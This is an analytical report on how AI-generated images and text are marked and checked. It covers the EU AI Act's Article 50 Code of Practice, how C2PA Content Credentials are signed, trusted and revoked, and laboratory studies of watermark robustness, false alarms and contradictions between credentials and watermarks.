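Providers may restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, because the results are less reliable and could mislead people. This is the clearest case of Ball's complaint, since ordinary readers cannot read the mark in the text.

A company may retire a detector only if the replacement can still read the company's older marks. If the company closes without a successor, it must hand the detector to the authorities. The watermark then stays in the content, but the public may no longer be able to check it.

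On request, the detector must also provide its result as a signed file for download. The file includes a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and a timestamp. Anyone can then verify which detector produced the result, when, and for exactly what content, which may matter in a court case. The signature does not prove that the result is correct. The result also does not automatically apply to a recompressed copy, because the copy has a different hash.

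### Tests of reliability and resistance to tampering

Signatories must test how often their detectors are wrong, both before release and regularly afterwards. The tests must include the signatory's own output and other material, and vary the length, size and subject of the content. The Code demands low error rates but sets no maximum. Until the field has recognised benchmarks, signatories may use their own tests, which the authorities can review. Two signatories can therefore both report that they comply even if one used much easier tests.

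Robustness tests cover compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrased text, and the loss that occurs when someone prints and scans a picture or films a screen. Signatories must then assess malicious behaviour, including removing marks and copying them from one item to another. Under the Code, a system succeeds against such behaviour if it can recognise that somebody has altered a mark to "misrepresent the origin of the content".

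This requirement deals with forgery more directly than anything in China's Article 6. However, it only requires the system to be assessed, and no measure expressly requires the detector to warn a user about a suspected forgery. Each company also tests its own marks. A watermark provider might assess whether its detector can recognise a copied watermark on a genuine photograph, but has no duty to compare that watermark with the camera record in the same file.

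The Code judges the marks and detectors together, so a strong watermark can compensate for fragile metadata. This approach makes sense when one mark has been stripped and the other remains, but it is less helpful when both are present and conflict.

### Interoperability by February 2027

At present a person who finds an unmarked-looking picture may have to try one company's watermark detector after another. Metadata is easier, because an open standard already exists. For watermarks, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can choose one or more of these methods:

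- a common access method that sends a query to the relevant companies' detectors
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories and open to others
- another solution that achieves a comparable result

Any of these would give the friend who received the flood screenshot a better chance of finding its watermark. Checkers would probably also find more disagreements. If one company's system generated a picture and another's altered it, a shared tool may find two genuine watermarks. The Code does not specify how the tool should present such a result or distinguish it from a forgery.

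### What the rules say about conflicting marks

The most useful provision on disagreement between marks requires a detection result to show, where technically feasible, whether it rests on metadata, a watermark, forensic analysis (which looks for traces of AI generation without relying on a mark) or another technique. If a detector finds a watermark but no metadata, routine removal of the metadata is a likely explanation.

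The reverse combination, valid signed metadata without a watermark, is more suspicious. If the metadata's hash matches the picture, a watermark that the provider added before signing should still be there. Its absence could mean that the detector failed or the picture was too simple to hold a watermark, but it could also mean that somebody misused the signing key. Comparing the two layers is a simple check, but the Code does not require it.

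No measure in the Code determines which mark prevails when marks disagree. Each signatory must provide a detector that shows whether its own system generated or manipulated the content, and another company's credential can support a different answer without affecting the detector's result. The Code therefore leaves in place the independent checks that Nemecek and colleagues described.

A fixed order of priority would also have drawbacks. Someone could discredit a genuine photograph by copying a watermark onto it if the watermark always prevailed, and a false credential could make a generated picture pass as a photograph if signed metadata always prevailed. But the Code could have set a procedure for conflicts without fixing an order, for instance by requiring detectors to report any conflict they find.

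The European Commission's July Guidelines do not fill this gap. They state that detectors should give a result people can read, indicating whether AI generated or manipulated the content, but they do not discuss what to report when marks conflict. Providers need not keep a full history of the content, although such a history would often show whether two marks are compatible.

Under one passage, marks and labels should not influence decisions on whether content is illegal, which limits the harm that a false mark can do. A platform that receives a complaint about a picture should apply the relevant law, whatever the picture's marks indicate about its origin.

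Deployers who sign the Code must also review the case when someone gives them a substantiated report that they have labelled content wrongly, and they must correct any breach of Article 50 without undue delay. This can help when a newspaper forgets to label its own AI picture, but it does not settle the matter when a photographer disputes a watermark detector's result.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

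Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, but the four-month extension for AI systems already on the market applied only to machine-readable marks. In those four months, a newspaper that made a deep fake with an older image generator had to label it visibly, even though the generator did not yet have to add a machine-readable mark. Content could therefore lawfully have a visible label but no machine-readable mark, as well as the reverse.

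Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

National market surveillance authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, which supervises AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. The authorities' powers began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). But for the first four months they could not demand machine-readable marks from older systems, which Ball estimated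 included most of the chatbots and image generators people had used that summer. That period ended on 2 December, when Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers of older systems now risk fines too. The marking duty is therefore still largely untested in practice.

### Who signed, and what Google and Meta objected to

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), and about half were small and new companies. By 18 November the total was 266. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and the deployers include Lufthansa, Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania. The November list of providers does not include Adobe, Midjourney or ByteDance under those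 names, but Article 50 binds providers on the EU market whether they sign or not.

Signing the Code mainly changes how a company demonstrates compliance. The authorities will concentrate on whether a signatory has kept its promises, and they may count this in its favour when they set a fine. Other companies must justify their own methods, for example by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

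Google had objected to much of the Code's second draft. It argued that the Code should require only one layer of marking, because Article 50(2) calls for "a machine-readable format", which can mean a single format. Under the Commission's Guidelines, a single technique can be lawful if it meets all four quality requirements, so the disagreement is about whether any existing technique does. Signed metadata is easily lost, and watermarks lack a common standard. On that evidence, the Code's requirement to use both is reasonable for content that people will share online.

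Google also wanted to drop the duty to preserve incoming metadata, partly because the metadata may be unreliable or contain personal information. It opposed signed reports and warned that free detectors would help attackers study the marks. If detectors remained compulsory, it wanted them to report only "Detected" or "Not Detected". That would have hidden the type of mark, which is the main clue available under the final Code when marks conflict. The concern about attackers is more persuasive, and the Code addresses part of it by encouraging limits on the number of requests and allowing restricted access to text detectors.

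The final text kept all four measures in some form but relaxed another requirement. According to Google, the second draft required a publicly readable watermark in addition to the ordinary one. In the final Code, a readable signpost is only one of the options for interoperability.

Google signed the Code of Practice in July but kept some of its reservations. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, warned on the company's behalf that more regulatory complexity could harm competitiveness and that overlapping labels could confuse people. Meta signed a few days later. It called for "clarity, rather than more confusion" and feared that a growing number of labels would overwhelm people, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

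The European Commission says the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act, separates compulsory measures from voluntary ones, and gives companies legal certainty at lower administrative cost. It has promised to review the Code at least every two years. The companies' concern about clutter applies to visible labels, which Article 50 requires for only a small part of AI content. It is a weak objection to hidden marks, which nobody sees without looking for them. Confusion about hidden marks is more likely to come from detectors that give different answers.

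### The Chinese and EU rules compared

| Question | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds machine-readable marks? | Providers, and platforms that distribute the content | Providers; Article 50 does not oblige platforms |
| Who adds visible labels? | Providers, users who publish unlabelled output, and platforms | Deployers |
| What is signed? | Nothing by law; a signature in the metadata is optional | Metadata and, on request, detection results, under the voluntary Code |
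| When is a visible label due? | When a service's output could confuse or mislead the public, unless the user asks for an unlabelled copy | For deep fakes and unreviewed public-interest text, but not in purely personal use |
| What happens when marks are missing? | The platform adds a weaker notice if it has a declaration or other evidence | Article 50 requires no notice from the platform; people can try other detectors |
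| What happens when marks conflict? | No procedure for comparing them; the order of checks usually leads to an AI notice | No rule on which prevails; the result shows the type of mark where feasible |

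## What a valid C2PA credential proves

In practice, the signed metadata that the EU Code calls for will usually be a Content Credential. When checking software fully accepts a credential, it has confirmed that a recognised signer produced the record, that nobody has changed it since, and that it belongs to the file, but not that the record is true.

C2PA revises its technical specification often. Version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) published in January, contains detailed rules for making and checking credentials. C2PA's July 2026 guidance on AI content already refers to version 2.4.

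### How a camera or program makes a credential

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera gathers its assertions, including the hash of the picture, into a claim. The claim also contains a hash of each assertion, so nobody can replace one unnoticed. The camera signs the claim with a private key and attaches a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms who holds the key.

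The certificate normally identifies a product or company, not the photographer. A separate specification, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation document their connection to the item.

The signing software can also send a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the time. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* compares this service to a notary. A camera without a network connection can record only its own clock time, which checkers don't use to decide whether the certificate was valid. Another program can add a trusted time-stamp later.

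When an editing program that supports C2PA opens the photograph, it normally keeps the camera's record and adds a new signed record that refers to the camera's. A checker compares only the newest record's hash with the file, because the older records describe earlier versions of the picture.

Version 2.3 also distinguishes between assertions the signer makes and assertions it only collects. If the photographer types in the caption "High Street, this morning", the caption is a collected assertion. The signature protects it from later changes, but the camera maker does not vouch for it. Nor does the camera maker vouch for a GPS location in the file's ordinary metadata, even if the hash covers that metadata. A tool that displays everything in one list can therefore make the camera maker appear to vouch for the caption.

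### Four questions about one file

A checker can answer three questions about a credential by computation. The fourth needs evidence from outside the file.

| Question | How to answer it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signature intact? | Verify the signature with the signer's public key and recompute the hash of each assertion | Someone changed the recorded time |
| Does the record match this file? | Recompute the file's hash | Someone brightened the picture in a program without C2PA |
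| Is the signer trusted? | Trace the certificate to an authority on a trust list and check for revocation | A company that no listed authority has certified signed the record |
| Is the statement true? | Look for other evidence | The record attributes a generated picture to a camera |

The checks can give different results for the same file. A brightened photograph may have an intact signature from a trusted camera maker and still fail the second check. Someone checking the file cannot tell from that failure whether somebody changed the picture or the software found the wrong record.

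The C2PA specification calls a record "Valid" if it is properly formed and unaltered, and the signer's certificate was in force and not revoked. The record is "Trusted" if the certificate also traces back to an authority that the checker accepts. A "Valid" record can therefore come from a signer nobody has vetted. Even when a record is "Trusted", that status describes the signer's certificate, not the accuracy of the record's statements.

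Tools should not display information from a record that is not valid. If they do, they must add a warning and must not attribute the information to the signer.

### A misleading picture that passes every check

Suppose someone displays the AI-generated flood picture on a large screen and photographs the screen with a C2PA camera. The camera records that it captured an image at 10:14 on Tuesday and signs the record. The signature is intact, the hash matches, and the maker's certificate traces back to the trust list. The statements are also accurate, because a camera did capture this image at that time. But most people who read "captured with a camera" would conclude that the street had flooded.

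Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this problem with a depth check for still images, which can verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat picture on a screen. The check would catch the flood example, but it would not detect a staged scene, which also has depth, or a photo of a real flood that somebody later posts under the name of another town.

Apple's system, which does not use C2PA's trust model, faces the same objection. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the pixel data at the sensor. Developers asked in response what happens when someone photographs a screen. Signing at the sensor leaves less opportunity to alter the data before it is signed, but it cannot show that the scene in front of the lens was what it appeared to be.

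### Recovering a lost credential

If a platform has stripped the credential, software may still find a stored copy of it by reading the identifier in a watermark or searching for a similar fingerprint. C2PA calls watermarks and fingerprints "soft bindings" because they can also match copies of the content in another size or format, whereas the hash is a "hard binding" that matches only one exact version.

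Slides from C2PA (2024) showed how a browser could do this lookup automatically when it detected a watermark. Version 2.2 of the specification later introduced a standard interface for such lookups, according to *SSL at the CAI OTS Forum 2026*, a conference report from the certificate company SSL.com.

A recovered credential proves less than one that arrived with the file. Suppose the flood picture's provider stored the credential, and the friend who received the screenshot recovers it. The signature is intact and the signer is trusted, but the hash does not match because the screenshot is a new file. Version 2.3 does not allow a watermark or fingerprint to replace the hash. The friend has good evidence that the screenshot comes from a picture the provider's system generated, but somebody may have since added a person or changed a street sign.

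Recovery can also return a genuine record for the wrong picture if someone has copied the watermark or two pictures have similar fingerprints. Many credentials include a thumbnail of the original, so a person can catch the obvious cases by comparing the thumbnail with the picture being checked.

### How signers should record AI generation and editing

C2PA's guidance *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), released on 30 July, gives developers a common way to describe AI content. Each record first states whether the software created a new item or opened an existing one. A source type from IPTC's vocabulary then shows how AI was involved, with separate values for content that a model made entirely, existing content that a model altered or enhanced, and composites with at least one AI-generated element.

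| Case | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| A picture generated from a prompt | "Created", with the time, the AI system's name and an AI source type |
| A photograph edited with AI | "Opened", a link to the earlier version, and an edit with an AI source type |
| An AI-generated object placed in a photograph | "Opened", then "placed", with the object listed as AI-generated |
| An AI-generated picture retouched by a person | "Opened", a link to the earlier version, and an edit marked as human |

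In the last case, the newest record mentions only human edits and links to an earlier record of the AI generation. If a tool shows only the newest record, the credential would seem to contradict an AI watermark in the picture, although the full history agrees with it.

The guidance also recommends marking which part of an item AI changed. For the Pixel 10 photograph without its lamp post, the mark could be a rectangle around where the lamp post stood. In one of C2PA's examples, a video's record shows that AI replaced a speaker's face between 32.5 and 47 seconds. Such marks would help people distinguish a small repair from a wholly invented scene, but editing tools may omit the location if they don't work in clearly defined areas. Providers can also record the model's name, the degree of human oversight, the prompt and any reference images.

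### Whether signers must disclose AI

C2PA does not require anyone to attach a credential. If a signer attaches a standard one, version 2.3 of the specification requires it to record whether the software created or opened the item. C2PA's guidance states that the record of a newly generated item "shall" include an AI source type, but it also tells developers to treat the guidance as advice and follow the specification where the two differ.

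A checker can detect when a record's opening entry is missing, but not when it is false. If a signer describes a generated picture as a camera photograph, the record can still pass every technical check.

Honest signers may not know that a picture is AI-generated either. Suppose someone opens an AI-generated picture without a credential in an ordinary editing program. The program may declare the picture AI-generated if it has that information, for instance because it called the image generator itself. Otherwise, the new record lists the picture's provenance as unknown. Checkers treat that as information, not as an error, so the edited file can still have a valid and trusted credential that never mentions AI.

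### What checkers do about an AI watermark

A checker that follows version 2.3 of the C2PA specification examines the assertions, any earlier records, the time-stamp, the certificate, the signature and the match with the file. These steps do not include running an AI watermark detector. The checker can reject a record that mentions adding certain watermarks without describing them, but this tests whether the record is complete and does not examine the pixels for a watermark.

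An AI watermark in a picture does not change the result of checking the picture's camera credential. This is why the same image could pass both the credential check and the watermark check in the experiment by Nemecek and colleagues. A separate tool could run both checks and report the conflict.

### Who decides which signers to trust

C2PA publishes a list of certification authorities that may issue certificates to approved cameras, programs and AI generators, and a second list of time-stamping authorities. To get a certificate, a company must put its product through C2PA's conformance programme. According to C2PA, the product undergoes a technical and security evaluation, and may then also have to supply live evidence of its security, such as confirmation from its hardware, when it requests the certificate.

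The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme to those that test Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. The programme checks that a product creates, signs and reads credentials correctly and protects them. An approved camera can still photograph an AI-generated image on a screen and attach a valid credential to the photo.

Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), which summarises a presentation from May of that year, describes two initial levels of assurance. At first, applicants vouched for their own compliance, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch the programme quickly. An early place on the list of approved products was therefore based at least partly on the maker's own claims.

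Before the programme existed, checkers relied on an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. According to C2PA, content signed while its interim certificate was valid will always count as valid under the older trust model. Checkers may consult both lists but must show which one applies.

During this transition, two tools can disagree about the same file even when both are working correctly. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's page on trust lists, C2PA's Verify tool still uses the interim list. A picture from a newly approved camera may therefore be trusted in another tool while Verify does not recognise the signer. Someone who sees both results could easily suspect forgery.

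### What revocation does to older files

Certificates expire, and the issuing authority can revoke one early, for instance if someone steals the private key. Whether files signed before then still validate depends largely on the time-stamp.

Without a trusted time-stamp, the checker compares the certificate's expiry date with the current date, so the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires. If the checker detects that the certificate has been revoked, it also rejects both old and new files, because it can't reliably tell which ones the signer made before the signing key was stolen.

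If there is a trusted time-stamp, the checker uses that time instead, so it doesn't matter if the certificate expires later. The best protection against later revocation is to also include in the record a reply from the certification authority, obtained at signing, confirming that the certificate was good. Version 2.3 then lets the checker accept the signature even if the authority has since revoked the certificate.

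If the record contains no such reply, the checker can ask the authority online. Under version 2.3, a revoked certificate passes at this stage only if the time-stamp is earlier than the revocation and falls within the period that the authority's new reply covers. That period is usually short and recent, so a photograph signed years ago may fail despite its time-stamp.

Suppose a thief steals a camera maker's key in May and the authority revokes the certificate on 1 June.

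| File | Evidence in the record | Likely result after 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph from March | Trusted time-stamp and stored reply | Accepted |
| Genuine photograph from March | No time-stamp | Rejected if the checker learns of the revocation |
| Forgery from 20 May | Trusted time-stamp and stored reply | Accepted |
| Forgery from July | Trusted time-stamp, no stored reply | Rejected if the checker learns of the revocation |

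The same rule keeps both the March photograph and the May forgery valid. A checker can also make an online enquiry under narrow conditions, but it might then reject both. Revocation is therefore much better at preventing future misuse than at separating genuine files from forgeries that have already been signed.

Online queries are optional because they can reveal to an observer which item someone is checking. A checker that skips the query may accept a file that another checker rejects. The specification requires a checker to report that it skipped the query, but a simple "verified" badge may not show this.

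### The case for C2PA

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. According to C2PA's announcements, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026. A shared format lets a camera, an editing program and a platform from three different companies read and extend the same file history. Otherwise, each company's credentials would need a separate checking tool, as most watermarks still do.

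The signature also makes a false statement riskier for the signer. Unlike plain metadata, a trusted credential identifies the certificate holder, so if a product repeatedly signs false records, investigators know which company to question. Honest photographers can also use the credential as evidence of a picture's origin that does not depend only on their word.

In February 2026, C2PA reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. That shows wide interest from organisations, but not how many pictures have a credential or how many still have it when people see them.

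### Objections and replies

The US research institute RAND, the World Privacy Forum and several security researchers have criticised C2PA, mainly over voluntary adoption, privacy, control of the trust list and exaggerated promises.

Because adoption is voluntary, a deceiver can use a tool that adds no credential. C2PA says it made use voluntary to leave creators in control, and its specification allows for regulators to build on the standard. This approach is reasonable for people who want to prove that their own pictures are genuine, but it does little to help someone identify a stranger's fake. Legal duties help only with companies that obey them. Apple's decision to build a separate system for its new phone also makes a universal standard less likely.

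The privacy objection is that a detailed history can expose people. A credential may contain the time, the location, a thumbnail of an earlier version or the text of a prompt, and a journalist's source could be at risk if any of these spread with the picture. C2PA replies that credentials need not identify a person, and strongly encourages developers to let users control what the record includes. A later editor can also remove many assertions from earlier records, but the new record must declare the removal, and the list of actions and the hash must stay.

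These protections are useful, but they depend on the software. Developers are encouraged, but not required, to offer a choice, and users can't easily remove information they don't know is there. The guidance does tell developers to get consent before including a prompt that may contain personal information. Separate systems also have this problem. InfoQ reports that developers questioned Apple's promise of anonymity because it depends on Apple's own cloud service.

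C2PA, whose steering committee includes some of the largest technology companies, has considerable power because it controls the trust list. Checkers may treat signatures from a small camera maker or independent software developer as untrusted if the signer lacks an approved certificate. C2PA's specification partly limits this power by allowing checkers to accept other lists and users to approve individual signers. For example, IPTC's *Origin Verified News Publishers List* includes news organisations such as Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

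The answer is weaker in daily use than in principle, because most people will probably keep the default settings, and checkers must include C2PA's list but need not include any other. But somebody has to maintain a list, since a checker that accepted every certificate would let anyone appear trustworthy. It is more practical to demand clear admission rules, independent audits and a way to appeal.

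Critics also argue that supporters promise too much when they present credentials as a remedy for deception. C2PA responds in its guiding principles, under which its specifications should not give "value judgments" about provenance data. The technical documents are consistent about this limit, but the publicity is less careful. C2PA's February announcement describes people attaching "trustworthy metadata" to their photos and videos, although the standard can show only that metadata is intact and who signed it.

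## Laboratory tests of missing, false and contradictory marks

C2PA's checks ignore watermarks, so a Content Credential can pass them even when a watermark contradicts it. In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues created such contradictions and tested whether software could find them by reading both marks. The software classified every test image correctly. Other recent experiments suggest that the method would make mistakes with weaker watermarks. Even a real contradiction can have an innocent cause.

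### Five combinations of credential and watermark

Nemecek and colleagues sort images by whether the file has a valid credential and whether a detector finds an AI watermark. If both marks are present, they also sort by whether the credential discloses that AI generated the image.

| Credential | AI watermark | Name in the study | What the marks show together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Not found | Silent Zone | Nothing about the origin |
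| Missing or invalid | Found | Fragile Provenance | Probable AI origin, with no second mark to confirm or contradict it |
| Valid | Not found | Authenticated Content | Only what the signer recorded |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | Verified Synthetic | AI origin, with both marks in agreement |
| Valid, does not disclose AI | Found | Authenticated Fake | Two accounts that seem to contradict each other |

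ChatGPT's picture of a flooded high street starts as "Verified Synthetic". A screenshot loses the credential but keeps the watermark, so it becomes "Fragile Provenance". If later processing also destroys the watermark, the picture enters the "Silent Zone". If the watermark is still detectable but somebody signs a new credential that doesn't mention AI, the picture becomes an "Authenticated Fake".

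Two of these names are misleading. "Authenticated Content" includes any AI-generated picture with a false camera credential and no detectable watermark. The researchers accept that this case is arguably more dangerous than a contradiction, because comparing the marks cannot reveal it. "Authenticated Fake" is accurate only if the watermark is right and the credential is wrong, which is true of the pictures in the experiment but not of every picture with such marks.

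### The experiment and its results

The researchers generated 500 pictures on a wide range of subjects with an openly available AI model. They prepared each picture in seven versions, which made 3,500 test images:

- one with no marks
- one with only a watermark
- one with a watermark and a credential that disclosed AI generation
- one with a watermark and a credential that described only a human edit
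- three more with the watermark and the misleading credential, after compression, slight cropping or a simulated screenshot

The honest and misleading credentials had the same signing certificate and differed only in what they recorded about the picture's history.

The researchers then submitted one watermarked picture three times to Content Credentials Verify, a public website for checking credentials. When the picture had no credential, the site reported that it had found none. When it carried the honest credential, the site identified it as AI-generated and named the model. When it carried the misleading one, the site presented it as human-edited and didn't mention AI. The watermark was present each time, but the site based its results only on the metadata.

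The joint check reads the credential, runs the watermark detector and assigns the image to one of the five combinations. It flagged all 2,000 contradictory images and none of the other 1,500.

### Why 192 matching bits is a strict threshold

The watermark in the experiment is a string of 256 bits. The detector reads 256 bits from any picture, marked or unmarked, and counts how many match the expected string. An unmarked picture should match about half of them by chance. The researchers set the threshold at 192 matching bits, or 75%, midway between chance and a perfect match.

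If each bit in an unmarked picture has an independent 50% chance of matching, the expected number of matches is 256 × 0.5 = 128. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from 128, is √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8. The threshold of 192 matches is (192 − 128) ÷ 8 = 8 standard deviations above the expected number. An unmarked picture has about a one in four quadrillion chance of reaching that threshold, so even a billion unmarked photographs would almost certainly produce no false alarms.

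The 500 unmarked pictures fit this calculation. On average they matched 50.2% of the bits. The lowest score was 41.0%, or 105 bits, which is about three standard deviations below 128 and roughly what one would expect from the most extreme of 500 pictures. The detector classified all 500 correctly, so none crossed the threshold. Nemecek and colleagues cite the lowest score as confirmation that the detector raises no false alarms, but the highest score would be the relevant one.

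*Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) uses a much lower threshold for another watermark whose detector also compares 256 bits. It counts 147 matches as a detection, which is only 2.4 standard deviations above the 128 expected by chance. About 1% of unmarked pictures would reach that threshold.

The lower threshold catches watermarks that processing has damaged. A picture that still has 160 matching bits counts as marked at a threshold of 147 but unmarked at 192. Two tools could therefore read the same bits from a picture and give opposite results, without any error or forgery.

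### How far the perfect score can be trusted

The perfect score is largely due to how well this one watermark survived, as the researchers acknowledge. The detector recovered an average of 99.9% of the bits from unprocessed pictures. The worst result after cropping was 90.2%, or 231 bits, which is 39 above the threshold. The joint check therefore only had to combine two very clear results. With a weaker watermark, some of the contradictory pictures would have fallen below the threshold and passed as "Authenticated Content".

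None of the 3,500 images was a camera photograph, and none had a valid credential without a watermark. The experiment therefore does not measure how often the check would wrongly flag an honest photographer's picture. Even for unmarked AI pictures, 500 tests without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, only false-alarm rates above about 0.6%. At that rate, a million pictures would produce 6,000 false alarms. The threshold calculation suggests a far lower rate, but it assumes that the bits behave like coin tosses.

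The joint check also defines disclosure too narrowly. It accepts only the source type for wholly AI-generated content, although C2PA's guidance has other source types for photographs edited with AI. Suppose the Pixel 10 owner erases the lamp post with a tool that adds a watermark and accurately records the edit in the credential. The check would class the photograph as an "Authenticated Fake" because the credential does not describe it as wholly AI-generated. This flaw would be simple to fix, but a platform that adopted the check unchanged would make many false accusations.

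The researchers signed the credentials with their own certificate, which no listed authority had certified, and the Verify site displayed a warning that the issuer was not recognised. They argue that a recognised certificate would remove the warning but not the contradiction. They are probably right, since a valid signature does not make a record true. But they did not show that an approved product would sign such a record.

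They also processed the pictures before signing them, whereas a social media platform receives a signed file and then compresses it, which breaks or removes the credential. A viewer on the platform would then find at most a watermark and no contradiction. The experiment is thus closer to what a newspaper's picture editor sees on receiving the original file than to what somebody sees when scrolling through posts. The researchers did not test any platform's moderation system, and they used only still images. Audio now needs similar tests, since OpenAI extended its watermarking and public checking tool to audio in July 2026.

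### Watermarks after ordinary processing

Lee and Cho tested eight watermark designs with five AI editing methods, each at four strengths. For every combination, they made 500 edits, such as swapping an object or changing the background or style. None of the edits was aimed at the watermark. They then applied seven further distortions separately, including compression, blur and brightness changes. The table gives the ranges for the main editing settings.

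| Watermark design | Detected after the AI edit | Detected after the edit and one further distortion, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac and PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| The other four | 100% | 99–100% |

A joint check that relied on Tree-Ring would miss more than half of the contradictions in the last column, but with the four strongest designs it would miss very few. The choice of watermark therefore affects the result more than the logic used to compare the marks.

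Repeated edits make the difference larger. After five edits in a row, the detection rate for Tree-Ring fell from 98% to 6%, while five other designs remained at 100%. Four of those five had still weakened, because the gap between the scores of marked and unmarked pictures had narrowed. A watermark can therefore be close to failing even when its detection rate is 100%. Developers could give earlier warning by publishing the scores as well as the rates.

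Smaller tests also show that survival depends on the combination of watermark and processing:

- *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) found that blurring wiped out several simple watermarks, while many TrustMark watermarks remained readable.
- The watermark in *AngelFingerprint* (2026) survived compression and cropping, but resizing was its main weakness.
- *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) reports almost perfect detection after moderate compression and weaker results after strong changes of brightness or contrast.
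- *SpecGuard* (2025) reports that about 99% of the bits were still correct after people shared pictures on platforms such as X.

In these four cases, developers tested their own watermark or system using different pictures and measures, so the percentages cannot be used to rank them. The results still show why a company's claim that its watermark is "robust" means little unless the company lists the operations it tested.

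Marks in text are much easier to miss. *Watermarking* (2026) used clean output from the AI system to set a text detector to miss about 10% of marked documents. On real-world text, the detector missed between 80% and 99.8% of them. It reported "watermark not supported" for nearly all marked documents, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of human writing.

The same study also tested a detector that can return no verdict. As the researchers replaced more of the words, the share of marked texts that tested positive fell from 88% to 3%, but the share wrongly reported as unmarked stayed within the 10% limit. Most of the heavily edited texts got no verdict. That is less satisfying for the user but much safer, and a picture detector could also withhold a verdict when the score falls between chance and a clear match.

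Published research has also shown that people can deliberately remove watermarks and copy them from one image to another.

### False alarms on unmarked content

The one-in-four-quadrillion estimate depends on the assumption that bits from an unmarked picture match at random. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such assumptions for ten watermarking schemes. It used 12 collections of text and 8 of images, most with 10,000 items, and 1,000 keys for each scheme. A key is the secret value that determines the hidden pattern, and a company normally uses the same one for all its content.

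Many published false-alarm rates are averages over all possible keys. If 90% of keys never flag a human-made item and the other 10% wrongly flag one in ten, the average false-alarm rate is 1%. But a company using one of the bad keys would wrongly flag 10% of the human-made items it checks.

Bad keys arise in image watermarks made of bits because the detector's readings are not perfectly random. If the detector reads a one slightly more often than a zero at some position in unmarked pictures, a key with a one there matches more often than it would by chance. Several such positions can raise the score of almost every picture.

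Dao and colleagues set the advertised false-alarm rate at 1% and called a key bad if its actual rate exceeded 1.5%. In the worst collection for each scheme, 11.9% of keys were bad for Stable Signature and 4.3% for VideoSeal, both of which are watermarks that work by matching bits. The average over all keys was below 1% for both, so a company that published only the average would hide the problem.

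Companies can also set the threshold by running the detector on a sample of unmarked content. That works if later content resembles the sample. With everyday photographs as the sample, the share of bad keys rose to as much as 26.4% for Stable Signature and 11.7% for VideoSeal in tests on other kinds of image.

The largest failure was in text. The researchers used ordinary web pages to set the threshold for a version of Google's SynthID text detector, and the detector worked well on similar pages. On computer code, every key performed badly, and the average key wrongly flagged more than a third of the unmarked files. The researchers suspect that Google uses this version but could not confirm it.

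The researchers recommend a much stricter threshold. To keep the overall risk at 1%, a company would set the average false-alarm rate over all keys at 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. At most 0.5% of keys can then be bad, meaning that their rate is above 0.5%, because any larger share would push the average above 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025%. The company therefore has at most a 0.5% risk of drawing a bad key and at most a 0.5% risk of a false alarm with a good one, which add up to at most 1%. With this threshold, the researchers found no bad keys, and detection of marked images fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. For one text watermark, detection fell from 99.4% to 89.4%. The method does not work for detectors that depend on a sample, such as the SynthID version they tested.

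The 192-bit threshold is stricter still and leaves a large margin for bias. If an unlucky key matched each bit with a probability of 60% instead of 50%, fewer than one unmarked picture in a million would reach 192. At 70%, about one in 25 would. The average of 50.2% in the experiment by Nemecek and colleagues shows no sign of such a bias, but those pictures all came from one AI model. Someone would have to repeat the test with the actual key on a large and varied collection of photographs before a newspaper relied on the detector.

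### Four explanations for a contradiction

Suppose a picture agency receives an image of a flooded street. A valid credential describes it as a camera photograph, but a detector finds an AI watermark. The contradiction alone does not prove that anyone meant to deceive the agency, because it has four main explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Why it may not settle the matter |
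|---|---|---|
| AI generated the picture and the signer did not disclose this | The AI provider's logs, or its stored copy of the picture | The provider may have deleted them or never kept them |
| Somebody edited a real photograph with AI | The original camera file and the pictures taken just before and after it | The photographer may have kept only the edited version |
| The watermark is a false alarm, or somebody planted it | A score only just above the threshold, or an identifier that belongs to a different picture | A copied watermark can score as high as a genuine one, and many watermarks have no identifier |
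| The signer or its software issued the wrong credential | The signer's records, the same error in other files, or a report of a stolen key | A small company may keep poor records, and nobody may have noticed the theft |

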